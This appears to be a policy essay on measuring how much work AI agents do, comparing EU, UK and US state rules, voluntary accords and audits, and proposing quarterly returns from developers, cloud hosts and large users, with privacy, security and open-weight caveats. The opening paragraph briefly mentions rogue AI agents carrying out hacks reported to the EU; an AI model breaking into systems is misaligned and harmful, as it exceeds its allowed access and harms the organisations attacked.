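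The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July break-ins before the public knew. The British rules, which apply to the financial firms that use AI, could produce more reports than the American ones because they will include near misses. But regulators would need a count of AI actions to interpret the reports.

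Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer can't make the auditors' pay depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of each audit report. The access and independence rules would also be good for checking statistics, but the auditors check compliance with the Act, which doesn't require any statistics on use.

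### Voluntary arrangements

In September 2026 six large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. The same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

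An evaluator inside a company can learn things that no form would reveal, such as whether staff read what they approve. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is an example. But each evaluator sees one company, and different evaluators may ask different questions. The company can also end the arrangement or withhold permission to publish.

Before August 2026, the EU relied on voluntary access to AI models, which varied by developer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a model for cybersecurity, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. The EU can now require access, but the Commission still calls informal discussions, which it has held with developers since 2025, a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

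### The closest things to a series on use

Some official figures on AI use are published regularly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses every year, and the share of firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million for the following six months.

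These series count firms and people. Like the UK survey of financial firms, they therefore miss growth in what each firm delegates to AI. No regular, comparable series shows how many consequential actions AI takes, how many of them a person approved, or which important functions would stop without it.

Some regulators could start to fill this gap with powers they already have. British financial regulators can require banks and insurers to supply information the regulators reasonably need for their work, so they could make their two-yearly AI survey compulsory. US bank regulators could propose adding a few lines on AI to the call report.

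New York offers the best opening for requiring usage data from developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, lets the office that enforces the Act consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and large developers pay the office's costs. A developer might object in court that the Act concerns catastrophic risk, not everyday use. The office could reply that the Act's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks and crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", so the amount of work models do unsupervised is relevant.

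### A periodic return for AI

No single type of company has all the information, so a useful return would need three groups of filers:

| Who files | What they can count | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Actions that agents request, length of unattended work, customers by sector | What an action did inside a customer's systems |
| Cloud hosts | Computing power rented, requests to models they host | What the work was for and who approved it |
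| Large users, such as banks and hospitals | Consequential actions, approvals, permissions, functions that depend on AI | Which model lies behind a supplier's product |

Most counts could be reported quarterly, and fallback time yearly. As with banks, requiring totals or averages for the whole quarter would prevent window dressing, in which figures are improved only for the reporting date. Permissions exist at a particular moment, so a regulator could ask which ones were in place on a past date that it had not announced in advance.

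Comparing developers' returns with their customers' would expose some omissions. Suppose a bank reports 6 million agent actions on one developer's models in a quarter, and the developer reports 9 million for the same bank. The missing 3 million might be failed attempts that only the developer counted, or actions by agents that a department runs without head office knowing. An auditor could find out by checking a sample of the logs. To match the records, both companies would have to use the same identifier for the bank and the same definition of an action.

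California's ban on false or misleading statements exempts a developer's statements if they were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. This exemption makes sense for opinions about risk. For statistics, small fines even for honest mistakes would give companies a reason to count carefully. US banks already face such fines.

A statistical unit should analyse the returns and publish totals on a fixed schedule. Like the US Office of Financial Research, it would need the power to demand missing data. It would also need a duty to alert the relevant regulator when a figure crosses an agreed threshold. The Drug Enforcement Administration left reports of suspicious opioid orders unread, which can happen when collecting data is nobody's main job.

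### Privacy and trade secrets

Developers would need to supply only counts in the return, not the conversations themselves. A government database of conversations would be dangerous, because people tell AI systems about their illnesses, finances and marriages. Some business customers pay for services under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, but even there the developer could count each request and delete everything else.

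Counting approvals is harder, because someone or something has to examine the context of each action. A sample would limit the intrusion. The margin of error (with 95% confidence) is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

If 20% of actions in a random sample of 10,000 had no approval, the true share is probably within 0.8 percentage points of that, even if the developer's systems took a billion actions that quarter. The sample would be large enough to detect a rise from 20% to 22%. This margin excludes classification errors, which might well be larger, so auditors would have to check some of the actions by hand. Software could classify most of the sampled actions inside the company, but customers would still have to accept that an auditor might read a few of their records.

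Confidential filing addresses much of the objection that reporting would expose trade secrets. It already protects the loan records that banks give the Federal Reserve, and all three American AI laws exempt reports on internal use from public records requests.

Publishing totals is harder because there are so few leading developers. If two developers' agents made 100 million payments in a quarter, and one developer knows that its own agents made 60 million, it can work out that its rival's agents made 40 million. Statistical offices often withhold a total when one or two companies account for most of it, so they might publish almost nothing about AI developers. Publishing rounded ranges or delaying publication would help. Totals from large users are easier to publish because hundreds of banks, insurers and hospitals would contribute to them. These totals also give the best measure of dependence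 on AI.

### Security and cost

A central database showing which hospitals and payment systems rely on which models would be useful to an attacker, which is probably the best argument against creating one. The unit could store names separately from figures and restrict access, as California's law does for internal-use summaries. It would not need passwords, details of security flaws or the models themselves. Some danger would remain, which is a good reason to ask only about functions whose failure would harm many people.

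Size thresholds would keep the cost down. Suppose 10,000 organisations use agents, and the largest 200 account for 80% of the actions. Full returns from those 200 and a short survey of 500 others would give a reasonable estimate of the total, and the remaining 9,300 would file nothing. The state laws add affiliates' revenue together, which stops a developer from splitting itself up to stay below the threshold. But revenue would be a poor test for organisations that use AI, because a small payments firm may let agents move more money than a supermarket chain does. A threshold based on how much agents can spend without approval would work better.

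### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download a copy and use it on their own computers. The developer then has no record of what that copy does. A cloud host may know that a customer has rented powerful processors, but not whether the customer is using them to run an agent or predict the weather.

A series based only on developers' returns could therefore be badly misleading. Suppose agents take 100 million actions in the first year, all through developers' own services. The next year they take 120 million, but companies run 40% of them on their own machines. The developers' total falls from 100 million to 72 million, although total use has grown by a fifth.

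Returns from large users would correct most of this error, because a bank knows what its agents do wherever the model runs. A survey could measure the share of AI work that smaller organisations run themselves. Neither would cover criminal groups or people who run agents at home. The return could therefore measure how far businesses and public services depend on AI, but investigators would have to look for deliberate misuse in other ways.
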